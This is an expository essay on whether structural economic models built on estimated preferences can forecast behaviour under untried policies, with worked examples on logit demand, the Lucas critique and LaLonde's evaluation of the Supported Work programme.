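# Do Estimated Preferences Predict Behaviour under New Policies? The Structural and Reduced-Form Debate

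## Predicting choices under a policy nobody has tried

Economists often have to predict how people will behave under a policy that does not exist yet, such as a new tax, a school voucher scheme or a railway. Structural economists estimate people's preferences from their past choices, then calculate what people with those preferences would choose under the new policy. Reduced-form economists measure the effects of policies that have been carried out, preferably in an experiment, and doubt that the assumptions needed to infer preferences from choices are reliable enough for forecasting. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, wrote that hardly any subject stirs economists more, and traced the split to disappointment with the structural models of the 1970s and 1980s.

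### Forecasting riders for an unbuilt train line

Suppose a city wants to predict how many commuters will ride a train line it has not built. Nobody there has ever taken the train to work, so the city has no ridership data. The planners want to predict a counterfactual, which is an outcome under a policy or environment other than the one that produced the available data.

In 1970, planners would have used a gravity model, a method the economist Daniel McFadden described in Access Magazine. They divided the city into zones, counted the trips between them, and fitted a formula in which traffic grows with the size of two zones and shrinks with the travel time between them. The formula fits existing traffic well enough, but it gives little guidance when the city adds a kind of transport that no zone has had. In 1971 McFadden, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on individual choice, proposed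 modelling each traveller's decision instead. His team went on to forecast ridership on San Francisco's subway before it opened.

The starting point is utility, a number that sums up how good an option is for a person, all costs and benefits included. Each person takes the option with the highest utility. The researcher sees only some of what goes into that number. Travel time and fare are on record; a bad knee or a fondness for the car radio is not. A random utility model therefore splits the utility of each option into a part v that the researcher can tie to recorded facts and a part that the researcher cannot see and treats as a random draw. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), pointed out, the randomness here stands for the analyst's ignorance. The commuter knows perfectly well which option is best. (Earlier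 psychologists had used similar mathematics but took choice itself to be a matter of chance.)

To get from utilities to shares, the researcher has to assume something about the unseen parts. If they are independent across options and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability that a person picks option i is

P(i) = exp v(i) / [sum of exp v(j) over all options j].

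This is the logit formula, which Train (2010), in *Logit*, called by far the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice. If the car has utility 1 and the bus has utility 0, their exponentials are about 2.72 and 1, so the car gets 2.72/3.72 of the commuters, or 73%, and the bus gets 27%. Adding a train with utility 0.5, whose exponential is about 1.65, raises the sum of the exponentials to 5.37. The shares become about 51% for the car, 19% for the bus and 31% for the train (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

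The train's utility of 0.5 is calculated from its attributes, since nobody has ridden it yet. Suppose the bus takes 50 minutes and the car 30, and commuters' past choices imply that each minute saved is worth 0.05 units of utility. The car's 20-minute advantage over the bus is then worth 1, and a train that takes 40 minutes has a utility of 0.5 relative to the bus. The 0.05 is a preference parameter, a number in the utility function. Researchers usually estimate such parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make people's actual choices most probable. Real applications include many attributes, such as fares, waiting time and the walk to the stop, but the method is the same. The forecast treats the train as a new combination of attributes that the old options already had, so it goes wrong if the train has some quality, good or bad, that they lacked.

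A second source of error is the logit formula itself. It predicts that when the train opens, the car and the bus each lose the same fraction of their riders, about 31%. The ratio of car users to bus users stays at 2.72 to 1, because the two shares have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can produce absurd results. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the standard example, in which a city with one blue bus route adds an identical red bus. With the utilities above, the formula gives each bus 21% and cuts the car's share from 73% to 58%, which means a fifth of drivers switch to the bus. Since the buses differ only in colour, one would expect the car to keep its 73% and the two buses to split the rest.

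The problem is the assumption that the unseen parts of utility are independent across options. Someone who dislikes the blue bus for reasons the researcher cannot see will dislike the red one for the same reasons. The same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of buses and trains, in which case the new line will draw more riders from the bus and fewer from cars than the logit formula predicts. That matters to a city that wants the train in order to reduce traffic. Betancourt notes that an extra bus would win over drivers in some cases, for instance if it shortened the wait. Richer models can also relax the independence assumption. The nested logit model lets the unseen parts of similar options be correlated. The mixed logit model, which averages logit formulas over groups with different tastes, can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. Both need more data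 and computation.

A dynamic discrete choice model extends the same method to choices whose consequences last for years. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the standard set-up. For example, a household might decide each year whether to keep or replace its car. The state s describes its current situation, such as the car's age. The transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′ after the household takes action a in state s. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight on future utility. At β = 0.95, a benefit next year counts for 95% of the same benefit now. The value of an action is then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × [sum over s′ of p(s′|s,a) V(s′)], where r(s,a) is the immediate utility and V(s′) is the discounted utility the household can expect from state s′ onward if it makes the best choice each year.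 Under the same Gumbel assumption, the choice probabilities keep their logit form, with Q in place of v. This model can capture effects that a static one misses. If the government announces a tax cut on new cars for next year, some households will put off buying this year, even though this year's prices have not changed.

### Structural models and two senses of "reduced form"

All of these are structural models, which are explicit models of choice whose parameters describe preferences, constraints and beliefs. Blundell (2017), in *What Have We Learned from Structural Models?*, identified counterfactual prediction as their distinguishing feature and noted that it requires more demanding measurement and stronger assumptions. These predictions rely on some parameters being policy-invariant, meaning that they stay the same when the policy in question changes. The argument, which Robert Lucas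 made famous in 1976, is that prices, taxes and timetables can change without changing the value of a saved minute.

"Reduced form" is a more slippery term, because its textbook meaning and its current meaning are nearly opposites. In the textbook sense, a reduced form is what a researcher gets by solving a structural model for its outcomes. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, use the example of a worker who chooses how many hours to work, trading consumption against leisure. To take a very simple version, let utility be the logarithm of consumption plus the logarithm of leisure. With T hours available, a wage w and other income I, the best choice of hours works out at

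h = ½ (T − I/w).

Someone with 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, a wage of $20 and $400 of other income works 40 hours. A reduced form is an equation with the outcome, here hours worked, on the left and the things the worker takes as given, such as the wage and other income, on the right. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, gives the classic market version, which solves supply and demand together to express price and quantity in terms of whatever shifts costs and tastes.

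A reduced form of this kind can make some predictions for new policies. If the worker treats a flat 20% tax on earnings as a wage cut, the researcher can replace $20 with $16 in the equation and get 37.5 hours. This does not require knowing the utility function, provided wages have varied enough, for reasons unrelated to the worker's tastes, to show how hours respond to them. Under an income tax with several brackets, however, the worker has no single wage to put into the equation, so the researcher has to go back to the utility function and solve the problem again. Galiani and Pantano likewise argue that exogenous variation in wages is enough to learn how wages affect hours, but that predicting the response to a complicated tax, especially a new one, may require the full model.

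"Reduced form" now means estimating the effect of a policy without modelling the choices behind it. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe the usual aim as measuring the impact of existing programmes by comparing a group that was subject to the programme with one that was not. But the two groups may differ in other ways. If a city gives half-price bus passes to everyone who asks, the people who ask will mostly be people who like the bus. In a randomized experiment, the city would decide by coin flip who gets a pass, so that on average the groups differ only in the pass. In a natural experiment, the researcher finds a situation in which circumstances assigned people almost at random, as when a programme has too few places and the authorities hold a lottery. Researchers also use comparisons that are less like random assignment, such as comparing the change over time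 in a town that adopted a policy with the change in one that did not.

Haile argues that most current uses of "reduced form" are wrong or incoherent, and that an experimental estimate is structural too, since it measures something defined only within a model of how the data arose. This seems right as a point about language, but the newer usage has stuck, and it marks a real difference in how much of the decision a researcher is willing to model.

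### What unlimited data would settle

Both schools argue constantly about identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the model's assumptions, would fix it at a single value. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, asks whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949 to separate this problem from that of small samples. A bigger survey reduces sampling error but cannot make an unidentified quantity identified.

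Lewbel's coin-flip example shows identification at its easiest. If chance alone decides who gets the treatment, the average effect equals the average outcome among the treated minus the average outcome among the untreated. Both averages are things that enough data would reveal, so the effect is identified, with no theory of why anybody behaves as they do. (Some assumptions remain, for example that one person's bus pass does not affect another person's travel.)

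Preferences are harder to infer from choices. In the logit model, adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves every share unchanged, so the data can reveal only differences in utility. This is harmless here, and it allows the planners to set the bus's utility at zero. A more serious problem arises if the car is exactly 20 minutes faster than the bus for every commuter in the city. The car's 73% share then fixes the gap in utility at 1, but the data can't distinguish the value of saving 20 minutes from the value of having one's own car. If only time matters, the 40-minute train has utility 0.5 and takes 31% of commuters. If time doesn't matter and the whole gap comes from liking the car, the train has the same utility as the bus and takes 21%. Both accounts fit the existing choices perfectly, and data on more commuters with the same 20-minute gap wouldn't help. To choose between the accounts,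 the planners would need data on commuters with different time gaps, or an assumption about how much time matters.

### Three tasks for policy analysis

Heckman sorts the questions that governments ask into three tasks. The first is to evaluate a past policy, for example by asking whether half-price passes raised bus ridership in the city that issued them. The second is to apply that result to a new setting, such as a city with emptier roads and worse buses. The third and most ambitious is to forecast the effects of a policy that nobody has tried, such as building the train line.

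The structural school claims to handle all three. The reduced-form school claims only the first, and can fairly say that a good experiment handles it with fewer assumptions than any structural model. Heckman, who favours the structural approach, does not credit the experimental framework with handling the second or the third, which is somewhat too strict. Rawat and Rust, who are just as committed to structural work, grant that reduced-form models can predict the effects of some new policies when past policies have varied enough. For example, if a country has had car taxes of many different sizes, researchers can predict something about the effect of another size without a theory of how people choose cars.

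Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past experience provides little evidence about the effect of a large cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of how Danes own and trade cars, using data collected under the high tax, and computed what would happen under other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions depend on the model, and they are hard to check against the data because the tax has varied so little.

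Predicting the effect of an untried change sometimes takes only a little theory. Heckman describes work by Stephen Cameron and Christopher Taber on the choice to go to college. Suppose that students enrol when the expected gain in earnings exceeds the cost. A $1,000 rise in the expected gain should then have the same effect on enrolment as a $1,000 cut in tuition. Because tuition varies, researchers can use its effect to predict the response to a change in returns, even if returns have never changed. The argument depends on students weighing the two sums equally. A student who cannot borrow might care more about tuition due now than about future earnings, and the predicted response to higher returns would then be too high.

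The schools now divide the work less rigidly than Heckman's scheme implies. Todd and Wolpin survey two decades of studies that use experiments to estimate or test structural models, then use the models to evaluate programme designs the experiments did not test. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) extends this combination to the planning of the experiment. The researcher designs the experiment so that its results, when analysed with a structural model, reveal as much as possible about which policy would be best.

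## Why preferences are supposed to survive a change of policy

The structural school's reasons for trusting preferences date from the 1930s and 1940s. Economists were then fitting the first systems of equations to national statistics, and they found that an equation could fit past data very well and still fail when conditions changed.

### Haavelmo's car and the idea of autonomy

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain the problem. Suppose someone who knows nothing about cars drives one on a flat, dry road and records the top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The resulting formula is accurate enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but it doesn't explain how the car works and may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still describe some parts of the car even when other parts change. In Haavelmo's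 terms, the physical laws have a great deal of autonomy and the pedal formula has little. He took the term from Ragnar Frisch. Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* recounts that Frisch had made the same complaint in 1938 about an early model of a national economy.

A relationship can have a good record without being autonomous, because autonomy depends on changes that may not have happened yet. In Haavelmo's example, cheap credit pushes prices up, and banks raise their interest rates whenever lending outpaces deposits. Interest rates and prices then rise together, and an economist could fit an equation to the pattern. But a government that tried to raise prices by ordering higher interest rates would lower prices instead, since the pattern existed only because of how banks were behaving. The economist could not foresee this from the form of the equation alone, without knowing something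 about banks.

Haavelmo also argued that an equation derived by combining several relations breaks when any of them changes, so it can't be more autonomous than those relations and is usually less so. Much of the structural case still depends on this argument. For example, the share of income that a household spends depends on its patience, its job prospects, interest rates and taxes. A change in any of these can alter the share, so patience should be at least as durable as the share.

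In 1943 Haavelmo discussed such questions by letter with Jacob Marschak, then research director of the Cowles Commission in Chicago, a centre of early econometrics. *The “meteorological” and the “engineering” type of econometric inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) presents the exchange. A meteorologist predicts a system that carries on as before, while an engineer has to predict what a system will do after someone has altered it.

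### Marschak's monopolist

How much an economist must know to advise on a policy was the subject of an essay that Marschak published in 1953. His example was a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that the firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars, that each unit costs $20 to make, and that the tax is t dollars a unit. Profit is then q × (100 − q − 20 − t), which is highest when

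q = 40 − t/2.

If the government has tried taxes of $10 and $20, it has seen the firm sell 35 and 30 units, respectively. An economist can draw a line through these two points and predict sales of 25 units, and revenue of $750, at a tax of $30. The prediction requires no knowledge of the demand curve or costs, and the economist need not believe that the firm maximizes profit. But it assumes that the response is a straight line and that demand and costs do not change.

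If the tax has always been $10, then sales have always been 35 units, and past sales alone don't show what would happen under another tax. To predict that, the economist needs the structure, meaning the demand curve, the cost of production and the assumption that the firm maximizes profit. Learning these from data requires another source of variation, such as changes in the price of materials.

Now suppose the government wants to cap the price at $50 and leave the tax at $10. Even a long history of tax changes would not show how many units the firm will sell under the cap. The formula gives 35 units, but at $50 customers want 50, and the firm will sell them because it still makes $20 on each. The formula depends on both the demand curve and the firm's freedom to set its price. The cap removes that freedom but does not change the demand curve.

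Whether past data are enough depends on the question. Heckman takes from Marschak's essay a principle he calls Marschak's Maxim, that economists should solve well-posed problems with minimal assumptions. Answering a policy question often requires only some combination of the structural parameters, which can be much easier to identify than each parameter separately. For the tax on the monopolist, for example, the line relating sales to the tax is enough. Economists have since built methods that rely on such combinations.

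Heckman credits the clearest definition of structure to a 1962 paper by Leonid Hurwicz, in which a relation is structural with respect to a class of interventions if it stays the same under all of them. The sales formula is structural for changes in the tax but not for a price cap. The demand curve is structural for both, though perhaps not for a ban on advertising, which might make people want the product less. Whether preferences are policy-invariant therefore depends on which policies are meant.

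### Lucas's argument

By the 1970s governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote such a model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, including output and prices; x covers the influences from outside the model, including taxes and other policy settings; and ε stands for random shocks. θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, economists held F and θ fixed, changed the future path of x, and compared the results.

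Lucas objected that F and θ summarize people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. How much of a tax rebate a household spends depends on whether it expects another one next year, and that depends on how the government usually behaves. Suppose policy follows a rule with parameters λ, apart from random departures η:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)).

Then θ is a function of λ, written θ(λ), so a new rule changes θ as well as the path of x. The standard simulations allowed for the change in x but ignored the change in θ, so estimates made under one λ could be badly misleading under another.

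The models forecast well a few quarters ahead, but Lucas did not accept this as evidence that they could evaluate policies. Forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors, which works well enough while θ drifts slowly but doesn't help predict how a new policy rule will change θ. Lucas conceded that Marschak and others had anticipated most of the criticism. His own contribution was mainly to trace the problem to expectations and to show, in three worked cases, how large the errors could be.

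**Consumption.** Suppose households spend a fixed fraction of their permanent income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run, which they estimate from their recent income. An equation relating their spending to current and past income will fit very well. The government then announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. If households spend 90% of permanent income, they raise their spending by $900 at once because they know the supplement will last. The fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might or might not last. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past income that halve each year, it predicts extra spending of about $470 in the first year and $690 in the second. This error fades over time, but Lucas showed that the error persists if the supplement keeps growing at a steady rate.

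**Investment.** Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect firms' purchases of equipment, treating every credit as permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, by getting firms to buy before the credit ends. For example, suppose a firm whose capital costs it 14% a year buys a $100 machine that loses 15% of its value each year. The price plus a year's cost of capital is $114, and the machine is still worth $85 at the end of the year, so using it for the year costs $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of a new machine to $90. It also lowers the value of the year-old machine to $76.50, because buyers can get the credit on a new one. A year's use now costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If everyone knows that the credit will be gone next year, the firm still pays $90 but ends the year with a machine worth $85. The year's use then costs $17.60,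 a saving of $11.40, almost four times as large.

Lucas also allowed for firms that invest less in years without a credit because they hope for one later. With these same rates, he found that if credits last one year on average and the gaps between them average five years, introducing a credit raises investment about 4.5 times as much as the Hall–Jorgenson method implies. If the credit comes and goes almost every year, the ratio is about 7. These figures assume firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought more realistic delays would probably reduce them, but he still expected the true effect to be several times the usual estimate.

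**The Phillips curve.** This is the historical tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a menu from which a government could choose. In Lucas's model each producer sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. If its price rises by more than it expected, customers may want more of the product, which is a real gain and a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case there is no reason to. The producer's best guess is to treat part of the surprise as a real gain, with weight

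(relative-price variance) / (relative-price variance + inflation variance).

Relative-price variance measures how much prices in single markets move against the average, and inflation variance measures how unpredictable the average is.

Suppose both variances are 1, so the weight is 0.5. Producers expect 2% inflation, and they raise output by 1% for each 1% real gain they perceive. If prices everywhere rise by 6%, producers face a surprise of 4 percentage points, treat half of it as real, and raise output by 2%. An economist studying this period would find that output exceeds its trend by 0.5 × (inflation − 2), and the government might conclude that 6% inflation every year will keep output 2% higher. But once producers expect 6%, there is no surprise, and output returns to trend. The government could try to keep surprising them by making inflation erratic. If that raises inflation variance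 from 1 to 9, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the same 4-point surprise raises output by only 0.4%.

Producers' willingness to respond to a real gain stays at 1% for 1% throughout. An economist who knew that number, the two variances and what producers expected could have predicted every outcome. Lucas's constructive proposal was to forecast under a new rule by estimating the parameters behind θ and working out how people will behave once they know the rule. He thought no model, present or future, could forecast the effects of improvised policies that nobody understands in advance.

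### Do preferences stay fixed?

Economists often attribute two claims to Lucas. The first is that equations describing past behaviour may stop holding when policy changes, and the second is that preference parameters will stay the same. Many later economists have treated the second claim as settled. Sergi quotes reports from the central banks of Israel and Switzerland that present their models as safe from Lucas's criticism, or likely to be, because the models derive the behaviour of the whole economy from households and firms that plan ahead.

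Lucas showed that θ can change with the policy rule even if tastes stay exactly the same. He assumed fixed tastes to isolate the effect of expectations, so his result isn't evidence that tastes survive a policy change. If tastes changed too, the old equations would still break. Haavelmo's point about ingredients doesn't establish that preferences survive either. It implies that preferences, if the economist has separated them correctly, are at least as durable as the behaviour derived from them, but that behaviour may not be very durable.

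Suppose the car has a utility of 1 for commuters and the bus 0, so that 27% take the bus. The city then halves bus fares for a year, and some people who try the bus come to like it. When the old fare returns, the car's advantage has shrunk to 0.6, and 35% of commuters take the bus. A structural forecast that held preferences fixed would have been 27%. Haavelmo had considered the possibility that a buyer who has reacted to one price change may see the next one differently. He thought economists could often repair the model by adding the person's past choices to it. The model would then hold fixed how the taste for the bus grows with use, rather than the taste itself. He said economists would have to try this to find out whether it worked in a given case.

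Some parameters are not preferences, even though modellers treat them as equally fundamental. Many central-bank models assume that a fixed fraction of firms, the Calvo parameter, can change their prices in any quarter. But firms facing high inflation have good reason to change prices more often. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) note in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* that critics constantly attack this feature because it may change with policy. Economists have since measured drift in such parameters across monetary regimes.

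Lucas was more careful than some of his followers. In the Phillips-curve case, he expected producers' responsiveness to be "reasonably stable" over time and across economies at a similar level of development. Sergi also quotes a 1979 article in which Lucas and Thomas Sargent said that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question, not a theoretical one. That seems right, since a model of optimizing households gives a reason to look for stable parameters in preferences but doesn't guarantee that those parameters are stable.

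### Sims and the Keynesian model builders

Christopher Sims accepted Lucas's logic but doubted that it often applied. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), he observed that academic macroeconomists had come to regard the usual way of comparing policies as discredited, and he defended a version of it. He argued that governments rarely adopt a new rule once and for all. They mostly make the next decision in a long series, and the public already expects such decisions to vary. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates by half a point this month has not changed the way it behaves, so people have no reason to change how they form expectations, and past data remain a fair guide.

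Lucas's own method also has a difficulty. To compare two rules, the economist assumes that people expected the old one to last for ever and will expect the same of the new one. But people with rational expectations would have known that the government might switch, and their behaviour under the old rule would already reflect that possibility. According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon showed that this leaves the strategy of Lucas and Sargent open to Lucas's own criticism. One reply is to model the switching too, as Lucas did for the tax credit. The switch then becomes another event that people knew was possible, which is close to how Sims saw policy.

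Lucas had already answered part of Sims's case in 1976, when he argued against relying on people to adjust slowly. An openly temporary income-tax surcharge, for example, should change spending habits at once, because households know that their long-run income has hardly fallen. Past behaviour may still be a good guide to the effects of small, familiar policy changes. Leeper and Zha (2003) proposed a way to identify such changes by comparing the direct effect of a proposed policy with past variation. They used vector autoregressions, which predict each economic variable from recent values of all of them. If the effect is unusually large, people may revise their beliefs about how policy works, and the forecast is likely to be poor. Many of the routine US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions they examined had effects within the usual range, but a tax cut far outside past experience presumably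 would not.

The economists who built the large models, mostly Keynesians, also accepted the principle but disputed its importance. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) collects their replies. Franco Modigliani agreed that policy can change the structure of the economy but objected to the applications of this idea. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people pay attention to a policy change only when it affects them directly, and complained that Lucas's side had not tested the idea. Lawrence Klein wanted to study empirically how people form expectations, whereas Lucas and his allies assumed that they form them rationally.

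A younger group, including Alan Blinder, Stanley Fischer and Robert Gordon, did test whether the parameters of their models, above all the Phillips curve, had shifted during the 1970s, and concluded that the instability Lucas described was not there. US inflation had reached 12% at the end of 1974 and unemployment had risen to 9% soon after, a combination that the old curve ruled out and that seemed to vindicate Lucas. The Keynesians had a simpler explanation, that supply shocks such as more expensive oil had raised both at once. They argued that adding those shocks to the models improved them more than rebuilding them around expectations did. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* similarly attributes the breakdown of forecasting models to large shifts that nobody anticipated, and argues that models that fail in this way can still be useful for policy analysis.

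These tests deserve more weight than they usually get, because Lucas's 1976 paper contains calculations and thought experiments but no statistical test of whether parameters had moved. But a test on a decade or so of data can easily miss a real shift, and parameters that survived the policy changes of the 1970s might not survive a larger change. Lucas and Sargent wrote in 1979 that if the Keynesian models had a record of stable parameters, particularly across breaks in policy, one would be sceptical of the importance of their own theoretical objections.

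## The case against structural assumptions, and the replies

Even if preferences are stable, wrong estimates of them are no use for forecasting. While macroeconomists argued about whether parameters shift with policy, economists working with data on people and firms had a more basic worry, that the estimates depended too much on the researcher's own choices.

### Leamer's complaint

Edward Leamer gave this worry its best-known form in 1983, in an essay called *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*. In textbooks, a researcher writes down a model, fits it once and reports the result with a margin of error. Leamer pointed out that real researchers fit many versions, adding and dropping variables as they go, and publish the one they like. The margin of error then means very little. If a policy has no effect and a researcher tries 20 unrelated specifications, the chance that at least one passes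 the usual 5% test of significance is 64%. (Specifications that use the same data are related, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.)

Leamer's main example was whether executions deter murder. Data on American states implied that executions prevented murders when researchers used some sets of control variables, and that they caused more murders when researchers used others. He thought the evidence too fragile to support either belief. He wanted researchers to fit a range of defensible models and publish the highest and lowest estimates. Structural work of the period was open to the same complaint. Heckman, who was sympathetic to the approach, notes that estimates of how taxes and wages affect working hours were sometimes absurd.

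### LaLonde's test

Leamer's method can show that estimates disagree, but not which of them is wrong. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, studied a programme whose effect an experiment had already measured. In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to Americans with very poor prospects: women on welfare, former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. They worked in crews of three to five that met often with a counsellor, at wages below those of a regular job. The organizers chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. After the programme, women who got a place earned $851 a year more than women who did not, and for men the difference was $886 (in 1982 dollars).

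LaLonde then set the control groups aside and worked as an economist without an experiment would. He compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, using eight comparison groups for the women and six for the men. These ranged from broad groups, such as all female heads of household of working age, to groups more like the trainees, such as women on welfare who were out of work. He applied the methods then in common use to each group. The table gives some of his results for the female trainees, who had earned $895 on average in 1975, before training.

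| Comparison group | Earnings in 1975 | Effect from comparing 1979 earnings | Effect from comparing growth, 1975–79 | Effect after controlling for all recorded characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental control group | $877 | $851 | $833 | $854 |
| Broad sample, first survey | $7,788 | −$3,363 | $3,578 | $536 |
| Female household heads, second survey | $7,303 | −$3,357 | $3,097 | $1,664 |
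| The same, on welfare in 1975 | $2,327 | $1,090 | $2,568 | $1,826 |
| The same, on welfare and not working in 1976 | $937 | $3,057 | $3,145 | $2,919 |

With the experimental controls, the choice of method hardly matters. With the broad sample from the first survey, training appears either to lower a woman's earnings by $3,363 a year or to raise them by $3,578, depending on the method. The first figure comes from comparing very poor women with women who already earned far more. The second relies on the assumption that, without the programme, the trainees' earnings would have grown by only $233 in four years, like those of the women in the survey. But the control group's earnings grew by $2,942 without training, because these women had applied while unemployed and many later found work.

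The last row is the most worrying. Those women looked just like the experimental controls before and during the early part of the programme, earning $937 against $877 in 1975 and $665 against $646 in 1976. A careful economist would probably have picked them. Yet by 1979 they earned $1,602 and the controls $3,819, so every method put the effect of training at about three and a half times its true size. Presumably women who apply for a job programme want to work more than other women with the same earnings, and neither survey recorded that. (The group had only 118 members, but the error is too large to put down to chance.)

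For men, the raw comparisons were worse. The trainees earned about $15,600 less in 1978 than all male household heads. They earned about $700 more than men who had been out of work in both 1975 and 1976. That difference is close to the true effect, but we know this was the better comparison group only because of the experiment.

LaLonde also tried Heckman's more elaborate method, which allows for unrecorded differences such as the wish to work. It models who joins the programme and uses the result to correct the earnings equation. The correction needs either an exclusion restriction, meaning a variable that affects earnings only through joining, or an assumption about the distribution of the unseen factors, usually that they follow a bell curve. These estimates came somewhat closer to the experimental ones, but LaLonde still found a "considerable range of imprecise estimates". Imbens and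 Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, add that there was no economic or statistical reason to prefer one of his exclusion restrictions to another.

In a paper that economists often cite against structural models, LaLonde tested only whether methods without random assignment could recover the effect of a programme that had already run. None of his estimates was a forecast from a model of preferences. Most came from ordinary regressions that did not model choice, and the closest he came to a choice model was his equation for joining the programme. His results therefore count at least as much against reduced-form work that lacks a good experiment, natural or otherwise, as against structural models. Structural forecasts also usually rely on data from people who chose their own circumstances, so the results bear on them too, though less directly.

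### Forty years of re-examination

Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that an economist could have rejected the worst estimates without seeing the experimental results, because a method must be wrong if it finds that training affected earnings before the training began. According to Heckman, the models that passed such tests closely matched the experiment. But Imbens and Xu point out that several methods can pass and still disagree. LaLonde's results for women on welfare also show that a comparison group can match the trainees' earlier earnings and still produce misleading estimates, though more years of earnings data might have exposed the problem.

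In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion. They estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics would be in the programme, and compared trainees only with people whose scores were similar. This discards most of a sample like LaLonde's, which compared a few hundred trainees who had almost no steady work with nearly 16,000 men, most of whom had steady jobs. Their estimates came close to the experimental effect, which was $1,794 for the trainees they studied. However, they had kept only the 62% of LaLonde's male trainees whose 1974 earnings were on record. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that the result depended heavily on this choice of men and on which characteristics went into the score.

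Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, several of them based on machine learning. They distinguished two conditions that were conflated in the older methods. Overlap means that every trainee has similar people in the comparison group. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, entry into the programme is as good as random. Researchers can check overlap and improve it by dropping people who have no counterpart. When Imbens and Xu did this for Dehejia and Wahba's men, using the larger survey for comparison, the estimates clustered around the experimental benchmark, which was $1,911 for the 164 trainees who remained. With the smaller survey, only 80 trainees remained. Their benchmark was $306, and the estimates were all negative, though too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

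Unconfoundedness is harder to check. As a placebo test, Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the programme could have affected them. The experimental data gave an estimate of roughly zero, as they should, but every method that used survey data gave a large negative one. The good match with the larger survey therefore looks like luck. It also hid errors that cancelled out in the average. Before the trimming, one method's estimates for different kinds of men ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, whereas the experiment implied a range from −$236 to $3,817. With LaLonde's original sample of men, the modern methods mostly gave negative estimates.

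Imbens and Xu do not rule out such methods, which seems fair. Data from a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, with six years of earnings before the win, passed their placebo tests easily. Better statistical techniques have removed much of the disagreement between methods, but methods that agree can all be wrong in the same way if the data leave out something important about who joined.

### The credibility revolution

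Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke answered Leamer's essay in 2010. They agreed with his diagnosis but argued that empirical economics had improved mostly because researchers had found better experiments and natural experiments, and much less because they reported more specifications. In a randomized experiment, the estimated effect is a difference between two averages, so researchers have few specifications to choose from.

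Structural work looked unattractive by this standard, and Angrist and Pischke were especially critical of models of market demand, including those that regulators use to judge mergers. These models, they wrote, restrict how consumers substitute between products in ways "about which we have little reason to feel strongly". The forecast for the unbuilt train line illustrates their objection. The logit model, which treats unseen tastes for the bus and the train as unrelated, predicted that driving would fall from 73% to 51%. If those tastes are instead identical, all the bus riders switch to the faster train, and driving falls only to 62%. Both models fit the existing choices exactly, so whether the predicted fall in driving is 22 points or 11 depends on an assumption about unseen tastes that nobody can check in a city without a train.

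They also objected that it is hard to see which features of the data determine the results. In a large structural model, a computer searches for the values of dozens of parameters at once, and each observation can influence all of them. A reader who doubts the result may not know which part of the analysis to question. Heckman partly agrees, saying that the complex computations make structural work less transparent and harder to replicate. Economists have since developed formal measures of how sensitive structural estimates are to each assumption.

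### What experiments assume

The structural school replied that experimenters also make assumptions but don't write them down. In a 2010 paper, Michael Keane gave the example of Angrist's own study of military service, which used the Vietnam draft lottery. Lottery numbers were random, and the army called men with low numbers first. The study assumed that a low number affected a man's later earnings only by making him more likely to serve. But an employer might have hesitated to train a young man with a low number, and the man himself might have stayed in college to avoid the draft. Either reaction would affect his later earnings even if he never served. Ruling out these reactions requires assumptions about how employers and students behave.

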